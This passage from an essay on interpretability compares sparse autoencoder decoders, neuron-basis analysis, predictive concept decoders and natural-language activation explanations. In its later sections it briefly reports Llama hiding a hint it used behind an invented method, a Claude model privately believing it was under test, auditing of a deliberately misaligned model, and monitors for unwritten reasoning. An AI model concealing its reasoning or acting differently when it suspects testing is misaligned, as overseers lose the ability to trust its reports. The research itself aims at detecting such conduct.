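Logan Riggs, who co-wrote the 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, raised a version of this objection to Abraham's deep sparse autoencoder. A standard dictionary has one nonlinear step, the threshold on its latents. Abraham's version with one hidden layer on each side has three, so features combine nonlinearly in both the encoder and the decoder. In a circuit that spans several layers of the model, these steps add up. Dictionaries at five layers would contain 15 nonlinear steps instead of five, in addition to the model's own.

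Abraham accepted the point and was willing to give up this microscopic analysis if researchers could still explain when latents are active. Riggs saw a trade-off between accuracy at a given L0 and simple circuits, and also doubted that L0 was the right measure. Rewarding a low L0 encourages feature absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive wherever a more specific one already adds its direction. For example, a latent for animals might be inactive on "dog" because the latent for dogs already adds the animal direction. Riggs was unsure what other measure would capture what researchers want.

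Abraham's answer works for labels that describe when a latent is active, because we can test those without looking inside the decoder. But it doesn't show what the latent contributes. The decoder has far fewer hidden units than latents, so many latents must share each unit. Researchers train dictionaries on language models because units there are shared in the same way. Another dictionary with a linear decoder could explain the hidden units, but it would add its own latents and reconstruction error.

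### Linear dictionaries also stand in for the model

The objection applies to linear dictionaries too. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal 2026 essay by Cammarata, describes any sparse autoencoder as a second model that researchers study in place of the network. Cammarata argues that this second model is mostly unnecessary because neurons are easier to interpret than the field believed. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, about 90% of neurons had one main job and about another 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

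Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that a neuron in an MLP layer adds its activation times one fixed vector. A latent with a linear decoder contributes to the reconstruction in the same way, but the neuron's vector is one that the model itself adds. However, neurons account only for what the MLP layers write, while a dictionary can decompose an activation that also includes the output of attention.

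If Cammarata is right, researchers need to justify using even a linear dictionary instead of the neurons. A nonlinear dictionary needs more justification because it puts further computation between the researcher and the model.

### The complexity tax

Linear dictionaries have a drawback too, because they can split a curved feature across several latents. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line already contains. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, they found ten that follow this count. Each is active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and for most counts two are active at once.

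The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten latents reconstruct this curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder directions. Within the six dimensions, the researchers replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count. This changed the model's prediction of where the line would break, so the model uses this part of the activation.

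Gurnee and colleagues say that dictionaries break a model into many small pieces and interactions, which they call "a kind of complexity tax" on the interpretation. The number of interactions grows when the model combines two quantities. To detect the end of a line, for example, Claude compares the character count with the line width. If ten latents represented each quantity, a circuit could contain up to 100 pairwise links between the two groups. The geometric description is shorter because it treats each quantity as a curve. An attention head rotates one curve to line up with the other at a particular offset, so the two match when a certain number of characters remains. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of that number.

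This is a good argument for describing some features as curves, but it gives less support to nonlinear dictionaries. The researchers found the curve by starting from linear latents. Their earlier attempts to probe and edit the model without these latents made little progress, because they were training probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then traced the curve from activations with known counts, so no decoder had to learn it. They warn that this approach takes a lot of researcher time and is hard to apply to concepts that nobody knows how to parametrise, and call for methods that find such structures automatically.

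A network decoder could replace the ten latents with one, but it would then store the curve in weights that other latents also use. This makes the description simpler only if researchers can recover the curve from those weights.

### Decoders that leave less to explain

Polynomials are one way to keep the nonlinear part readable. Dooms and colleagues argue that a latent's role depends on which others are active alongside it, so an explanation needs interactions that are explicit and computable. Adding two quadratic latents gives another quadratic latent, and its coefficients are the sums of theirs. For instance,

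(x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂²

Each latent on the left contains the product x₁x₂, but the products cancel in the sum. A researcher can see this from the coefficients without running the model or collecting data. Two ReLU latents generally don't add up to a single ReLU latent, so a researcher usually can't simplify their sum from the coefficients alone.

This reply works only while the polynomial stays small. Dooms and colleagues themselves warn that unlimited flexibility leads to trivial solutions and defeats interpretation. Readable coefficients show what the dictionary computes, but researchers still have to test whether the model computes the same thing.

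Another option is an additive decoder, in which each latent i adds its own curve, gᵢ(zᵢ), to the output. Researchers can plot each curve by varying one latent, then label positions along the curve as well as the concept. Circuit tracing still works because the incoming links to a later latent can still be added together. If r is that latent's row of encoder weights, the direct link from latent i is r·gᵢ(zᵢ), instead of zᵢ(r·dᵢ) for a linear decoder. The virtual weight becomes a function of one number, which researchers can tabulate from the weights.

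For a feature like the character count, a pair of latents may work better than one. Gurnee and colleagues treat the position along the curve as the model's estimate of the count and the distance from the origin as its confidence. A decoder could represent both as

s·c(t)

where t is the position, c(t) is the corresponding point on the curve, and s is the strength. The two latents interact, but only with each other. When s is zero the pair adds nothing, so the decoder can distinguish an absent concept from one at the start of its curve.

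Additivity alone doesn't prevent packing, since the tens-and-units decoder described earlier is additive: it has a single latent as its input. Limiting how often a curve can turn would rule that decoder out. An additive decoder also leaves an error wherever the model stores a joint effect of two concepts. None of the language-model experiments described above trains an additive decoder with curved parts.

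### What each purpose tolerates

How much the second-model objection matters depends on what researchers want from the explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes their team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems and measuring progress empirically. By that standard, a tool may contain unexplained parts, as long as its results can be checked.

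Detecting a concept requires only the latent's value, so the decoder doesn't matter after training. Almost any encoder is acceptable if it beats simpler detectors on labelled examples it hasn't seen. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons, chosen without labelled examples, generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A dictionary should be compared with both search and trained classifiers. The encoder matters more if the aim is to detect what the model itself has computed, because a strong encoder can compute properties that the model never uses.

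A flexible decoder is acceptable for predicting behaviour because researchers can check each prediction against what the model does. They also need a baseline that reads only the prompt. If the baseline predicts the behaviour equally well, the activations have added nothing, and the decoder may simply be good at predicting how language models respond.

A nonlinear decoder can be acceptable for steering if it changes smoothly and the codes stay within the range used in training. A low-degree polynomial is safer than a deep network because the researcher can work out in advance how an edit will grow. The decoder should also steer better than a fixed vector of equal length. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons' output vectors steer about as well as trained methods, so there is little reason to accept a more complicated edit unless the concept's representation is curved.

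Researchers can accept the least nonlinearity in a dictionary when they are reverse-engineering a computation. If two latents interact in the decoder, a circuit diagram can make that interaction look like a step in the model. An additive decoder avoids this problem, and a polynomial decoder is usable if researchers can list its few large interactions. A general network decoder is a poor choice for this purpose, even if its reconstruction error is low. A stronger encoder is less of a problem if the decoder stays linear, but it makes the causes of a latent's activity harder to trace.

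### A language model as the decoder

The objection is strongest when the decoder is a language model. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained such a system on Llama 3.1 8B. The encoder is a standard linear map followed by top-k, with 32,768 latents and 16 active for each token. A matrix maps this sparse code back to a vector, and a lightly fine-tuned copy of Llama takes the vector as input and answers questions about what the original model is doing.

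In the first stage of training, the researchers cut each passage of web text into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each. The encoder compresses the activations at the middle tokens into codes, and the decoder learns to predict each suffix token from those codes and the suffix tokens before it. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its codes have to be useful for many different questions. The training doesn't reward the system for reconstructing the activations.

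One published example shows how much the decoder can add to the labels. The system message implied that the user was male, and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The decoder received only the activations from the user's message and had to identify which gender the assistant was assuming. The relevant latents had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", though neither name appeared in the user's question. A person could guess the link, but the labels describe only particular names, so the decoder has to infer the gender from them.

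Huang and colleagues checked the system in several ways:

- **New kinds of question.** They trained the decoder on 78 user attributes and tested it on gender and age. With enough training data, it matched LatentQA, a similar decoder that reads the full activations. A version with a frozen encoder from a sparse autoencoder did poorly.
- **Explanation scores.** With less than 36 million tokens of training data, the latents scored better than those of sparse autoencoders. With more data, sparse autoencoders with 50 active latents overtook them.
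- **Secret hints.** They asked for the 9,950th to 9,999th prime numbers and supplied each answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked directly, Llama tended to invent a clever method, while the decoder more often revealed the hint.
- **Injected concepts.** They added a vector for one of 58 concepts to the activations of a message that said only "Hi." The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself.

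The injected concepts provide the clearest evidence because the prompt didn't mention them. In the hint test, the decoder could succeed by recovering the prompt's words from the activations, and some of its answers repeat the phrase "top-secret shortcut". These answers were correct, since the researchers had confirmed that Llama needed the hint. But the test included no prompts with a hint that Llama didn't use, so it doesn't show that the decoder can distinguish a hint that was used from one that was merely present.

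The code also leaves out information that the decoder could have used. On one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), the decoder recognised the harmful request more than three times as often when it was given the full activations instead of the sparse code, even though it had never seen full activations in training. On another type, the version with 16 latents recognised 50% of cases, while every other method recognised less than 30%.

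A sparse code lets researchers audit an answer by checking which latents were active. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited safety, but the decoder's answers cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active latents had a label that mentioned legal or formal contexts. Huang and colleagues call this independent evidence because a separate procedure wrote the labels. But the same label also mentions full stops and future events, so the latent may be active on many unrelated prompts. The latent was also part of the decoder's input. Removing it from the code and checking whether the answer changes would be a more informative test.

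Their other example has better support. Llama often makes mistakes such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases when asked what non-numerical concepts the model was considering, and date-related latents were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier work found that suppressing date-related neurons in Llama corrects the error. That evidence comes from changing the model itself, so it doesn't depend on the encoder or the decoder.

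Huang and colleagues argue that linear directions are useful because they give a short summary that people can inspect and a decoder can elaborate on. They don't claim that their latents are the true units of the model. This standard is reasonable for an assistant that answers questions, but it isn't enough for anyone who wants to know how the model reached its output, because the decoder may arrive at an answer differently than the model does.

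### Translating activations into text

The natural language autoencoders described earlier go further and replace the latents with English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that training for reconstruction doesn't explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions, so evidence of either quality has to come from separate checks.

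On three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training and revealed traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods. In another test, automated auditors investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those that could read the descriptions did better than those that couldn't, and sometimes succeeded without access to the model's training data.

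These results show that the descriptions can usefully guide an investigation, but individual sentences still need corroboration because they may be false.

Reading concepts from an activation doesn't require a language model. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer. Researchers build the map by measuring how small changes in an activation affect the model's later computation, grouping similar activations, and giving little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, the lens revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Although the fitting procedure is complicated, the finished lens has no hidden layers to explain.

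*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic now puts more weight on tools of this kind. The team used to mainly try to break models down into interpretable components and describe how those components interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. Monitoring has also become more urgent, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving more tractable and that Anthropic already uses such tools in its production monitors, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
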